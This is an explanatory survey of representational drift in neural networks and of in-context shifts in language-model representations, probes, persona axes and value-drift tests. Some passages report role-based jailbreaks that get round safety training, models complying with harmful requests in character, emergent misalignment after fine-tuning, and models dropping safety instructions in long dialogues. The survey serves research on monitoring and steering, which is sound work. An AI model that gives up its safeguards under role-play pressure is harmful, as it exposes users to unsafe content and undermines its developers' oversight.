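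Pairs of neurons with similar responses to sounds tended to have higher noise correlations in later recordings. But higher noise correlations did not predict similar responses later, according to an account by CRM, the mathematics research centre in Barcelona where Eppler works. Eppler had expected the connections to keep the activity stable. The order in time instead fits Hebbian learning, in which neurons that respond together become more strongly connected. Simple linear models reproduced the pattern only when they combined Hebbian learning with random changes in the connections. This evidence for changed connections is indirect, because noise correlations can also come from shared inputs.

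*Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* provides more direct evidence, from mice that wore goggles limiting their vision to a narrow range of stripe angles. The goggles changed the direction in which the neurons' preferred angles drifted but not how far. In the accompanying model, random changes in the connections cause most of the drift, and Hebbian learning steers it. Learning tends to keep each neuron's preference where it is under normal vision, but adapts it to the new surroundings when the goggles are on.

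### Telling the causes apart

In an artificial network, the experimenter can change one suspected cause at a time and see whether the drift changes as predicted.

| Proposed cause | What to change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the weights | Stop learning but keep the noise | Movement continues, and performance eventually suffers |
| Move towards flatter solutions | Switch between label noise and update noise | A different activity statistic shows the slow trend |
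| Ignored inputs | Remove the irrelevant part of each input | Drift slows or stops |
| Random change restrained by Hebbian learning | Narrow the range of inputs | The direction of drift changes more than its size |

Varying the learning rate also helps distinguish drift caused by ignored inputs from drift caused by weight noise. In Pashakhanloo's formula, halving the learning rate makes drift from ignored inputs eight times slower per update. Drift from weight noise of a fixed size should hardly change in the same network.

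Experimenters can't identify the cause of drift from its unevenness unless they know the learning rule. In Pashakhanloo's compression network, weight noise turns the representation equally fast in every direction, while ignored inputs turn it faster in some directions than in others. But in the network of Qin and colleagues, weight noise also causes uneven drift.

Aitken, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks*, used the shape of drift to compare several kinds of noise. They first described drift in two sets of recordings from mouse visual cortex. Responses drifted most along the directions in which they already varied most, and the most active neurons tended to become less active. They then trained image networks until their accuracy was stable, kept training them, and compared the drift in the last layer before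 the output with the drift in the mouse data.

The representations hardly drifted when the only noise was the random choice of training images. Aitken and colleagues then tried five other kinds of noise: random numbers added to the units' activity or to the weight updates, random scaling of activity, and dropout of single weights or whole units. They tuned the strength of each to best fit the mouse data. Dropout of whole units matched best, followed by dropout of weights. Dropping only the most variable units worked about as well, even though it affected an average of 17 units at a time instead of 42. Dropping the least variable units caused little drift.

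Dropout may resemble something in the brain, such as inhibition that silences neurons at random, but the match doesn't establish this. Other mechanisms make neurons drop in and out, including the changing thresholds in the model of Haimerl and Machens. In both the mice and the networks, the size of the change hardly depended on lag, and a fluctuation around a fixed average would look much like this. Aitken and colleagues point out that drift could still accumulate over other timescales.

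Their networks also show how performance can stay high when representations change a lot. Linear classifiers fitted at different times pointed about 71 degrees apart on average, yet an old classifier was still 86 per cent as accurate as a new one. The network's own output weights turned by only 2.6 degrees over five passes through the training data, because the drift was almost perpendicular to them. This needn't be a special protective mechanism, since with so many dimensions even random change falls mostly in the null space of those weights.

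### Drift while a network learns new tasks

Most of these studies continue training on familiar material, but learning new tasks may itself cause drift. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) cites modelling by Devalle and colleagues in which storing new memories keeps overwriting connections, gradually changing the activity patterns of old memories. Van der Veldt and colleagues predicted that drift would occur only with training methods that don't explicitly prevent weight changes.

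Si and Qin tested this prediction with the sequences of 20 image tasks and 18 cognitive tasks. They trained the image networks in four ways:

- Ordinary training used only the examples for the current task.
- Replay mixed stored examples from earlier tasks into the training, 300 for each class of images.
- Learning without Forgetting made the network imitate the old outputs of a copy saved before the new task.
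- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalised changes to the weights that mattered for earlier tasks.

The EWC penalty is

(λ/2) × sum of Fₖ(θₖ − θₖ*)²,

where θₖ is a weight, θₖ* is its value after an earlier task and Fₖ is an estimate of its importance for that task. In the two-weight network, a strong penalty of this kind would hold the weights near (1, 1) even though (2, 0.5) gives the same output.

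Ordinary training caused forgetting, as expected. Replay preserved accuracy on old tasks best, but its representations of the first task's images still moved further with every task, which is representational drift in the strict sense. The imitation method was intermediate in both retention and drift. EWC nearly froze the representations, which impaired later learning.

The individual vectors moved more than the relations between them. Under replay, the linear CKA between neighbouring checkpoints was 0.87 to 0.97 in the last three of the network's four stages, and it was still about 0.68 to 0.80 after 19 further tasks. Much of the movement was therefore close to a rotation, although we need a baseline from shuffled inputs to judge how high these values are. The vectors changed more slowly in the earlier stages, but the relations between images were least stable in the first stage, where the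 CKA was only about 0.64 even between neighbouring checkpoints.

The results for the recurrent networks are clearer because accuracy hardly changed. Under replay, almost every accuracy on every task learned so far, at every checkpoint, was at least 0.95. Most of the exceptions came when the networks had just learned to respond in the direction opposite a stimulus and Si and Qin tested them on responding towards it. Meanwhile, the similarity of the networks' whole sequence of activity during a trial fell steadily, to 0.59 between the first and last checkpoints. The units' average activity over a trial was more stable, with a similarity of about 0.63, and the timing of each unit's activity was less stable, at about 0.43. These similarities are for the longest lag, so each of the ten networks contributes only one pair of checkpoints.

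Si and Qin didn't add noise to the weight updates to produce this drift. That suggests new learning alone can cause it, though random sampling of training examples may also have contributed. In the image networks, representations drifted more with replay than with imitation, and more with imitation than with EWC. Si and Qin couldn't test whether this order holds in the recurrent networks, where they compared only ordinary training and replay because imitation and EWC did not learn the sequence reliably enough.

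The image comparison supports the prediction of van der Veldt and colleagues, but it can't isolate the effect of protecting weights because Si and Qin did not match the methods for performance. They also report the EWC results at one high penalty strength, λ = 500,000. A weaker penalty might have allowed more drift and more learning.

### The price of a stable code

A further experiment by Si and Qin kept the training method the same. They used replay throughout but added a penalty for moving the representations of the first task's images away from where they had been after that task:

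λₐ × average of ‖r_now − r_old‖² / average of ‖r_old‖².

They applied the penalty to the last two stages of the image network and varied its strength, λₐ. A stronger penalty reduced the drift and left accuracy on the first task about the same, but it lowered accuracy on new tasks while the network was learning them. Limiting the drift therefore made the network less plastic, even though the old task didn't need that protection.

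The two-weight network shows how this can happen. Suppose a second output reads the same middle unit through a weight fixed at 0.5, and it too must equal the input. The middle unit's activity then has to be 2 for an input of 1. If the original two weights can change freely, they can go from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5) and make both outputs correct. If a penalty holds the activity at 1, the network can't learn the second output. But if the second output's weight can also change, the network can raise it to 1 and get both outputs right without changing the activity. How much a stable code limits learning depends on how many other ways there are to solve the new task.

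Si and Qin acknowledge this limit. The penalty changes the whole training problem, so it may obstruct learning for reasons unrelated to natural drift, and a better-designed penalty might obstruct it less. Their notation also suggests that they applied the penalty to the same probe images they used to measure drift. If so, the probe images influenced training, and the representations of other first-task images may have drifted more.

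### Whether drift helps learning

Several researchers think drift may be useful. In *Stability through plasticity*, Natrajan and Fitzgerald model it as a search through network states that all produce the same behaviour. This search can lead to states where memories are more robust. Aitken and colleagues note that dropout helps keep artificial networks from overfitting, or learning accidental features of their training examples, and suggest that similar noise could benefit the brain.

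In *Drift to Remember*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make the strongest claim, that drift reduces forgetting in artificial networks. Their system, DriftNet, uses noise to keep a network moving between good solutions, saves copies along the way and groups them by task. For a new input, it uses the group whose members agree most with one another. On a sequence of tasks from a standard ten-class image dataset, DriftNet averaged 80.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 19.2 per cent for a system that kept a fixed number of recent copies.

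DriftNet remembers old tasks because it stores old weights and retrieves the right ones, which the comparison system can't do, so this doesn't show that drift protects memories inside a network. Noise helps by making the stored copies differ enough for DriftNet to identify which group of copies suits an input. In a simpler simulation with two tasks, DriftNet chose the right group about half the time when there was very little noise, which is no better than guessing. It was right about 94 per cent of the time with moderate noise, and fell back to chance with too much.

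The amount of drift alone can't explain any benefit to learning, as the unit swap in the toy network shows. If the experimenter swapped many units between tasks, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, the similarity of the vectors would drop sharply, but the network would learn the next task exactly as well as before because only the numbering of its units would have changed. Any benefit must come from particular kinds of movement, such as a move to a flatter solution or one that makes room for a new task.

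Si and Qin consider their results compatible with two explanations. Drift may support later learning, or it may only be an unavoidable result of the weight changes that learning requires. To test the two explanations, they propose experiments that vary drift while holding constant retention, performance on new tasks and the total change in the weights. The evidence so far supports the conclusion that a network often needs the freedom to change its representations in order to learn, but nobody has shown that it benefits from changes that learning doesn't require.

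A developer who wants a frozen probe to stay accurate could hold whole layers still, but this could make the system worse at learning. Refitting or realigning the probe leaves the system free to change. A possible compromise is to penalise movement only along the probe's direction, which restricts one dimension out of thousands. Si and Qin did not test this, and the network might keep the probe's reading steady while its representation of the concept moved to other directions.

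## How representations shift when the weights are fixed

An in-context shift can change how a model represents a question between turn 1 and turn 50 of a conversation while its weights stay fixed, whereas the drift described in the previous section requires the weights to change.

### What attention does to a repeated question

Language models are transformers, networks that hold a vector for every token and revise it layer by layer. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from the token itself and from earlier tokens:

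h_new = h + Σ aⱼvⱼ, with aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / Σ e^(sᵢ).

Here vⱼ is the information that token j supplies, sⱼ is a score for its relevance to the current token, and aⱼ is its share of the attention. The shares add up to 1. The model's weights fix the rule for computing v and s, but the results depend on the text.

Suppose the last token of a question enters a layer as (1, 1). With no earlier text, attention adds (1, 0) from the question's own tokens, so the new vector is (2, 1). If a long conversation comes first, and its tokens supply (−3, 0) and take 75 per cent of the attention, the layer instead adds 0.25 × (1, 0) + 0.75 × (−3, 0) = (−2, 0), so the new vector is (−1, 1). A frozen probe that checks whether the first number is positive now gives the opposite reading, although no weight has changed. A real model repeats this step in dozens of layers.

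The amount and position of earlier text matter as well as its content. If 10 question tokens and 10,000 earlier tokens all have the same score, the question tokens get only 0.1 per cent of the attention. For them to get half, each would need a score about 6.9 higher than the earlier tokens. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) cites findings that models give the earliest tokens a disproportionate share of attention and make too little use of information in the middle of long prompts.

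In these models, attention draws only on earlier tokens, so later turns don't alter the vectors of a question asked at turn 1. Asking the same question again at turn 50 produces new vectors. Clearing the context therefore ends the shift, but it doesn't undo drift in the weights. One message can produce the shift and another can undo it, so it needn't build up gradually. The same transcript produces the same shift every time, apart from rounding differences. An experimenter can delete a single turn and measure the difference, which is much harder with a single step of training.

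### Factual answers that changed sides

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, by Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tests most directly how far such shifts can go. The experiments mainly used the chat version of Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights. The researchers prepared yes/no questions, half of which had the correct answer "yes". Some were generic questions about the model's own identity or basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Others concerned the subject of a particular conversation, such as whether the model has qualia (subjective conscious experiences).

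They put each question to the model twice, once with "Yes" filled in as its answer and once with "No", and recorded the vector at the answer. This captures how the model represents both answers, whichever it would have chosen itself. They then fitted a linear probe for factuality on 90 per cent of the generic questions and tested it on the rest. They fitted another probe in the same way on questions about ethics. The summary measure was

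margin = sum over questions of (score of the correct answer − score of the wrong answer).

If the probe gives the correct answer a score of 3 and the wrong one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If it gives the correct answer −1 and the wrong one 2, the question adds −3, because the probe scored the wrong answer higher.

Both probes failed on a three-turn script in which the user announced that it was "opposite day" and two examples showed the model giving reversed answers. By the end, both margins were negative. The probes had apparently learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally also the true or ethical one. The experimenters therefore refitted the factuality probe on examples from both empty contexts and opposite day, so that its direction would have to be correct in both. They did not track the ethics direction through the later conversations.

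One of those conversations, part of a published exchange with another model, was about that model's consciousness. In the other, a scripted role play, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. The experimenters replayed both to Gemma as though it had written the replies. The factuality margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions but became negative for questions about the subject of the conversation. Gemma's own answers changed similarly.

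| Questions | Correct with empty context | After opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not reported | Not reported | 0% |

The chakras result is easier to interpret than the one on machine consciousness, where the "correct" answers depend partly on the experimenters' judgement. The generic questions were also not all equally safe from the conversation's influence, since a conversation in which the model claims to be a god evidently affects its answers to identity questions about being a language model.

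The margin reversed in much the same way when the experimenters repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, so the effect didn't require replaying a script. The 12-billion-weight Gemma changed similarly but less, and the 4-billion-weight one changed little. The margin also reversed for Qwen3 14B on opposite day, but the experimenters couldn't use that model for the consciousness conversation because it answered only 52.2 per cent of those questions correctly with an empty context.

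Changing a model's vectors to control its behaviour can go wrong for the same reason. The experimenters found a direction that pushed Gemma towards answering "yes" in an empty context. After the chakras conversation, the same push made it answer "no" more often to questions about chakras. But after the consciousness conversation, the push still worked as intended on questions about consciousness, so success in one long context doesn't guarantee success in another.

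### A changed belief, a role, or a misread direction

The reversal could mean that the model had come to believe the claims, that it was playing a character who believed them, or that the probe had never detected factuality.

The evidence doesn't fit well with a lasting change of belief. In a script where two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. At the end of the chakras conversation, the experimenters added one exchange in which the user announced an evaluation and the model criticised its earlier replies. The margin moved much of the way back, though not above zero. Science fiction stories produced far less change than the conversations, even when the story was about a model named Gemma becoming conscious. Lampinen and colleagues take this difference as support for the role-play explanation, because a conversation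 casts the model as the speaker and a story doesn't.

It is harder to tell whether the model is playing a role or the probe's direction has been misinterpreted. The probe may detect something like "what the current speaker would present as true". On generic questions, that would usually match the truth, even for a speaker who believes in chakras, so the probe would look reliable until the conversation reached a subject the speaker was wrong about. The opposite-day training rules out one such confusion, but not all. The whole representation is less likely to have rotated, because the same probe still sorted the generic answers correctly.

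Refitting the probe on the conversation's own questions would not settle the matter, because it would hide the reversal, as realignment can.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) provides some of the strongest evidence that a role can leave the representation of truth mostly intact. The study had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures and five typical characters from past eras. It compared false claims the character would have accepted, such as Darwin's belief that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, with false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) made the model identify as the character in every test. Truth probes scored the character's false beliefs slightly higher than the other falsehoods, but still classified them as false. Giving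 the model up to 32 biographical questions and answers also had only a small effect.

Some changes to the weights had larger effects. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. On a scale where 0 is the model's average score for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones, this training raised the scores of falsehoods that denied or excused historical atrocities by 0.28. Ordinary fine-tuning on a historical character raised the scores of that character's false beliefs by only 0.05. When challenged, the misaligned model defended its false claims 56 per cent of the time, compared with 14.2 per cent for the model trained on characters. The misaligned model's truth direction had rotated by about 55 degrees, so Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a new probe to each fine-tuned model.

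Their results for prompted characters seem to conflict with the reversals in Gemma, possibly because telling a model to be Darwin makes the pretence explicit, as a story does, while the chakras conversation presents the claims as the model's own. But the studies used different models, questions and probes, and nobody has compared explicit and unannounced roles with the same probe. The evidence so far fits a temporary role better than a new belief. Either way, a lie detector built on the probe would have misclassified the answers about chakras.

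### The Assistant Axis

A model's role may be measurable. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B for a direction that separates a chat model's usual character, a helpful assistant, from other characters.

They chose 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and jester, and wrote five system prompts for each. Every prompt came with the same 240 questions, giving 1,200 responses per role. Another language model judged which responses were fully in character. For each role, the experimenters averaged the activity over all the tokens of those responses, and they did the same for responses without a role. The axis is the difference between two averages:

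v = average for the default assistant − average of the role vectors.

A response's position is its projection onto this axis, h · v. A high value means the activity resembles the usual assistant's. The axis is close to the direction in which the role vectors vary most, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three models.

To see how the position changes during conversations, the experimenters had another language model play the user. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains, using five invented users with 20 topics each. The domains were coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. The position moved only slightly in coding and writing conversations, staying in the assistant's usual range, but ended far lower in the therapy-like and philosophical ones. The same pattern appeared in all three models and with three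 different models playing the user.

Much of the movement came from the latest message, even though the downward curves look like a gradual slide. A statistical summary of that message alone explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in position. Requests for checklists, edits or technical explanations kept the model near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures or demands that it describe its inner experience moved it away. The history still matters indirectly, because each message depends on what came before. In one conversation, Qwen began as a broker of inside information, but a series of ordinary how-to questions brought its activity back to the assistant range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the repetitions.

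Distance from the assistant only partly predicts whether a response will be harmful. When Qwen was given a role in one turn and a harmful request in the next, its position after the first turn correlated only moderately with harmful responses in the second (0.39 to 0.52). The "angel" and "demon" roles lay at similar distances, but Qwen complied more often as the demon.

The axis may also depend on the language of the conversation. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) built a similar assistant direction in several languages. Its cosine similarity with the English direction averaged 0.92 for languages with abundant training data and 0.71 for those with little. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses such an axis only as a measurement scale and does not claim it is the only assistant direction. A shift on one axis therefore shows that activity has become less like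 a particular average, but the experimenter still has to find out how the model's behavior has changed.

### What activation capping gains and costs

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to keep models near their usual character. Activation capping sets a lower limit, τ, on the projection:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0), where v has length 1.

Suppose v is (1, 0), τ is 2 and the current vector is (0.5, 3). Its projection onto v is 0.5, which is below the limit τ, so capping changes the vector to (2, 3). A vector with a projection of 3 would not change. Capping changes only the component along v, so the model keeps whatever else it represents about the conversation.

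The best settings applied the cap at every token in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They cut harmful responses to jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent. These jailbreaks were prompts that tried to get round the model's safety training by assigning it a character. Overall performance did not fall on four benchmarks covering instructions, general knowledge, arithmetic and emotional intelligence. In replayed conversations with distressed or deluded simulated users, the capped models stopped encouraging isolation and gently suggested contact with other people.

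Many of the jailbreaks still succeeded with capping. Without it, they worked 65 to 89 per cent of the time across the three models, so a 60 per cent reduction would leave 26 to 35 per cent. Other settings did reduce performance. Lu and colleagues chose their settings by the results on these same jailbreaks and benchmarks, so new tests may show a smaller benefit or some loss of performance.

The limit also affects ordinary responses because it is set at about the normal assistant's average projection. Roughly half of the normal projections fall below it if they are spread evenly around that average. None of the four benchmarks tests fiction or role-play, where users may want the model to move away from its usual character. Capping also requires access to the model's internal activity, and the experimenters tested it only on open, non-reasoning models.

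### Long coding sessions and conversations between models

A model whose activity stays stable during coding may still answer other questions differently afterwards. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) took a real coding session of 1,242 turns, stopped at 12 points and asked 23 models about themselves, such as what their favourite programming language was. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler with the same length and turn structure. Another model scored each response from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual assistant manner. Seventeen of the 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower after the coding session than after the filler.

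Across 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first measurement, a tenth of the way through, and declined slightly afterwards. Compaction, where the software condenses the context to save space, made almost no difference. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had similar effects to the real session, so the shift depended on the kind of material in the context, not on the history of one project. A reminder of about 78 tokens restored the usual manner, but restating the instructions also worked, so the remedy may not be specific to this shift.

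The size of the effect is uncertain because five judging models disagreed even on its average direction across the 57 sessions. It also varies greatly between the models tested. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all. All these figures measure responses rather than internal representations. Ding, Yu and colleagues tried to reproduce the behaviour by changing internal activity along one direction but failed.

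Conversations between models may have attractor states, patterns that a conversation tends to settle into wherever it starts. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, both between copies of one model and between different models. A separate network turned each response into a vector of 384 numbers. These vectors describe the text, so the study can't show what happened inside the debating models.

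To remove the effect of subject matter, Ko and Geiping subtracted the average vector for each topic:

x = e − average e for that topic.

Debates between copies of the same model moved from a starting region shared by all models towards one typical of that model. Three repetitions with different random seeds ended in similar places, as did discussions without assigned sides. Ko and Geiping's main evidence that these regions are distinct is the average squared distance from a model's endpoints to those of the nearest other model, divided by the first model's own spread. This ratio ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, but it can't fall below 1 and would exceed 1 even if the two sets of endpoints had the same centre, because the distance between them includes the spread of both.

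The other evidence supports a more modest claim. Endpoints grouped by model more than chance would predict, but the score for this grouping was only 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. For five of the eight models compared, the spread across topics grew between the start and end of the debate. A strict mathematical attractor would draw nearby paths together, so "characteristic habits" may describe this behavior better.

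In debates between different models, each model usually ended between its own typical endpoint and its partner's. On a scale from 0 (its own endpoint) to 1 (its partner's), Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67. Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Haiku does. Some of the measured shift toward the partner may be chance variation, because the same recorded endpoint serves as both the starting point and one end of the scale. Comparing a second set of same-model debates with the first would show how much shift to expect without a different model.

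### Sudden breaks

A student's small experiment, posted on an online forum, suggests that models may abandon an instruction suddenly. It covered 26 long dialogues with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, of which 14 tested an instruction to avoid contractions such as "don't" and 12 tested safety instructions. The student recorded activity in all 80 layers at six points, from turn 5 to turn 30. The model broke its instruction in 21 dialogues, and the student classified 20 of these breaks as sharp, most often around turn 10.

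Recordings were five turns apart, so a change spread over four turns can look like a single jump. The outcome also makes changes look more sudden, because a response either contains a contraction or doesn't. All 12 safety dialogues failed, leaving no successful ones for comparison. Two layers appeared to predict failure with 85.7 per cent accuracy, which would be 12 of the 14 contraction dialogues. Guessing "failure" every time would have been right for 9 of them, and with 80 layers to choose from, some pair is likely to do well by chance. The experiment covers one model and includes no interventions, so it is a reason to measure every turn but not evidence of a general rule.

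*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) found that a model's confidence in its answer fell gradually before the answer changed. The experimenters repeated a misleading message up to four times and checked the probability that the model gave to its original answer after each round. If that probability fell from 90 to 75, 60 and then 45 per cent, for example, the stated answer would change only at the last step.

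### Measuring a shift across turns

The experimenter first fits a probe on generic questions, including some that reverse the expected answer, and then freezes it. The probe must also work in the format of the conversation, because otherwise a change of format could look like a shift in the representations. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted their probe on plain text and tested it on statements that appeared as chat messages. It reached an AUC of 0.92 at layer 56 of Llama but fell to chance at layers 24 to 30.

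After every turn, the experimenter adds each question to a fresh copy of the conversation, with both answers filled in, and records the margin separately for generic and conversation-specific questions. The experimenter then uses comparison contexts to measure how much of the change comes from length and topic. The figures in this invented example are average margins per conversation-specific question.

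| Text before the question | Margin | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | Starting point |
| Neutral conversation with the same number of tokens and turns | 4.5 | Length: −0.5 |
| Factual conversation of that length on the same topic | 3.5 | Topic: −1.0 |
| Conversation under test | −2.0 | Its claims and the model's role in it: −5.5 |

A reader who compared only the first and last rows would attribute the whole change of 7 to the conversation's claims. The subtraction assumes that the effects add up, which may be only roughly true. A version that presents the same claims as an explicit story can help separate the effect of the claims from the effect of the role.

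To test the effect of position, the experimenter moves the decisive exchange to the beginning, middle or end of the conversation and fills the remaining turns with neutral text to keep the total length constant. *Beyond Continuity* (Sinha, Steck and Ostuni, 2026) found a position bias in all ten models tested, and many carried irrelevant material across a change of subject, so it is also worth adding a few turns on a new topic and measuring how long the shift lasts. Clearing the context should then return the margin to its starting value, within the test-retest floor.

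Each condition needs several conversations, just as a training study needs several seeds. The experimenter should plot each conversation as its own curve before averaging. If ten curves each drop once by the same amount, the first at turn 1, the second at turn 2 and so on, their average falls in a straight line, although no conversation changed gradually. Finding out whether an agent also pursues different goals requires separate tests of its choices.

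## Testing whether values changed too

To find out whether a system's values have drifted, experimenters have to test what it favours and refuses at the same checkpoints where they measure its representations, because either the values or the representations can change without the other.

### Four possible results

Suppose a customer-service model has to decide whether to refund a customer who has lost the receipt. One layer represents the request as (4, 1), and later layers refuse the refund if the first number is above 3. After further training, the experimenter could find any of these results.

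| | The model still refuses | The model now gives the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Representation unmoved | (4, 1), and the limit is still 3 | (4, 1), but the later layers now refuse only above 5 |
| Representation moved | (4, 9), and the limit is still 3 | (2, 1), and the limit is still 3 |

As in the toy network, the longest move, to (4, 9), doesn't change the decision, while a move a quarter as long, to (2, 1), reverses it. The decision also reverses in the top right cell, where a recording from this layer would show no change.

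"Unmoved" describes only the layers, tokens and inputs that the experimenter recorded. If all of a network's activity stayed the same, its choice would too, apart from randomness in word sampling. Recording more layers would therefore detect the case in the top right cell, but not a change that appears only with inputs outside the probe set.

All four results occur in practice, at least for answers to questions and simple tasks. After the conversation about consciousness, Gemma's answers on that subject changed along with their representation, while its answers about general facts and their representation stayed mostly the same. Si and Qin's recurrent networks stayed accurate while their activity moved steadily away from its earlier pattern. Llama 3.3 70B comes close to the fourth result, in which behavior changes but the representation doesn't. When told to be Darwin, it took on the role,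 but truth probes still classified Darwin's mistaken beliefs as false.

### Building a test of choices

The scenarios in a value test should involve a conflict. If one option is better in every respect, almost any system will choose it, and the test will detect only the most drastic changes. A more sensitive scenario would set the company's rule on receipts against the needs of a customer who is short of money, and use a refund amount that the model sometimes grants and sometimes refuses.

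The experimenter then varies the pressure. In one version the customer only asks, in another the customer promises a five-star rating, and in a third a manager also complains that ratings are falling. A weakened value may still hold without pressure, so the versions with more pressure can show a change earlier. With 40 scenarios, three levels of pressure, five wordings and five replies to each, the test produces 3,000 replies per checkpoint.

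Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, turned replies of this kind into a measure of drift. They put 550 questions to each model, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, and generated five replies to every question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each reply supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. A model's value on topic T is the average:

v(T) = average over questions and replies of (p_support, p_neutral, p_oppose).

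The drift magnitude for a stance is its average at the later checkpoint minus its average at the earlier one. If average support goes from 0.30 to 0.45, the magnitude is 0.15. Drift time is the share of training steps a stance takes to come within the 95 per cent interval of its most extreme value. These questions are about opinions, so they measure the position a model's answers express on an issue, not how the model would act as an agent.

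Most of the noise in such a test comes from randomness in the models' replies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) analyses six comparisons between fine-tuned models, in which this randomness accounted for 73 to 96 per cent of the variability and the scorer for 2 to 16 per cent. Generating more replies therefore reduces the noise more than scoring the same ones twice.

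Extra wordings help less than new scenarios, because a model tends to respond similarly to paraphrases of one question. The same paper measures this with a design effect, which is 1 if paraphrases behave like independent questions. It ranged from 0.9 to 3.0. If this is the usual ratio of variances, 3,000 replies with a design effect of 3.0 give about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. So the experimenter should resample whole scenarios, as with the probe set.

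The experimenter also needs to count refusals and neutral replies separately. *VAL-Bench* (2025) contains 115,000 pairs of prompts on disputed issues, and a language model judges whether the answers to each pair are consistent. Claude models scored almost four times as high as GPT models, but refusals explained much of the variation between models, since a model that declines both prompts doesn't contradict itself. In a drift study, an update that makes a model decline more often could therefore appear to have strengthened its values.

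A questionnaire in which the model describes itself takes less effort to run than a set of scenarios, and isn't necessarily worse. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) compared three profiles of 75 simulated personas with personality ratings from an online community. The self-reports had an average correlation of 0.62 with the ratings, compared with 0.57 for profiles based on behaviour in scenarios and 0.52 for those based on open-ended behaviour. But the same model produced all three profiles, so any agreement between them may partly reflect its general style of answering. Personality traits also differ from rules that an agent must follow under pressure. The agent's actions are more direct evidence of whether it follows those rules.

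### Choosing a baseline

A test that starts too late can miss the most important change. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compares a model's later behaviour with its behaviour at the first checkpoint of the same conversation. This measures stability, so a model that misrepresented the persona from the start could get a perfect score by continuing to do so.

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) studied simulated societies, comparing each persona's values in its first two conversations with its values over its whole history. By the strict measure, 1.9 per cent of GPT-4o's personas drifted and 6.4 per cent of Gemma-4-E4B's. But the values of the population as a whole ended up distorted compared with those the experimenters had assigned. The low drift rates suggest that much of this distortion was already present in the first two conversations. The comparison also makes late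 changes look smaller, because the whole history includes those conversations. The baseline should therefore include the intended values as well as the first measured ones, and later measurements should use only recent behaviour.

Values can also shift in a conversation without any deliberate pressure. In *Model vs. User* (2026), conversations began with a strong expression of the value the model favoured and moved towards a milder level, closer to the user's, even when the experimenters did not steer the model. Tests of value change therefore also need a neutral conversation of equal length for comparison.

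### Keeping the judge fixed

Two judges can use the same scale very differently. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment, had two language models score every turn. One scored 52.4 per cent of turns as 0, while the other scored only 8.9 per cent as 0. The second judge's averages were 0.49 to 0.80 points higher. If a developer replaced the first judge with the second halfway through a run, the chatbot would seem to have become much worse even if its behaviour had not changed.

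A provider may also update a judge without announcing it. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) points out that falling scores could then mean either a worse product or a changed judge, and uses a fixed set of human-labelled examples to tell them apart. Suppose the refund model's average score falls from 80 to 72. If the judge still agrees with the human labels on 95 of 100 stored replies, as it did before, the model has probably changed. If agreement has dropped to 85, the judge has changed, and the experimenter can't yet tell whether the model has too.

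The safest method is to save all the replies and score them again at the end of the run with one version of the judge. An open-weight judge is useful because the experimenter can keep a copy of it.

Agreement between several judges is weaker evidence than it seems. The four language-model judges in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* agreed closely, but the same four models also played the personas, and no human ratings confirmed the scores. Bhatia and colleagues, however, checked a sample of 100 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92 per cent of them.

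### When training changes the weights

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers, ranked by people or other models, to produce the kind ranked higher. Bhatia and colleagues tested four Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, at checkpoints throughout both stages.

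Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the data. When a small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of a neutral reply about immigration rose by 0.38. The drift time was 0.09, so most of the change came in the first tenth of the training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, its neutrality hardly changed but its support for immigration rose by 0.15. These shifts matched the most common stance in each dataset, since about 72 per cent of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67 per cent of those in Alpaca were supportive.

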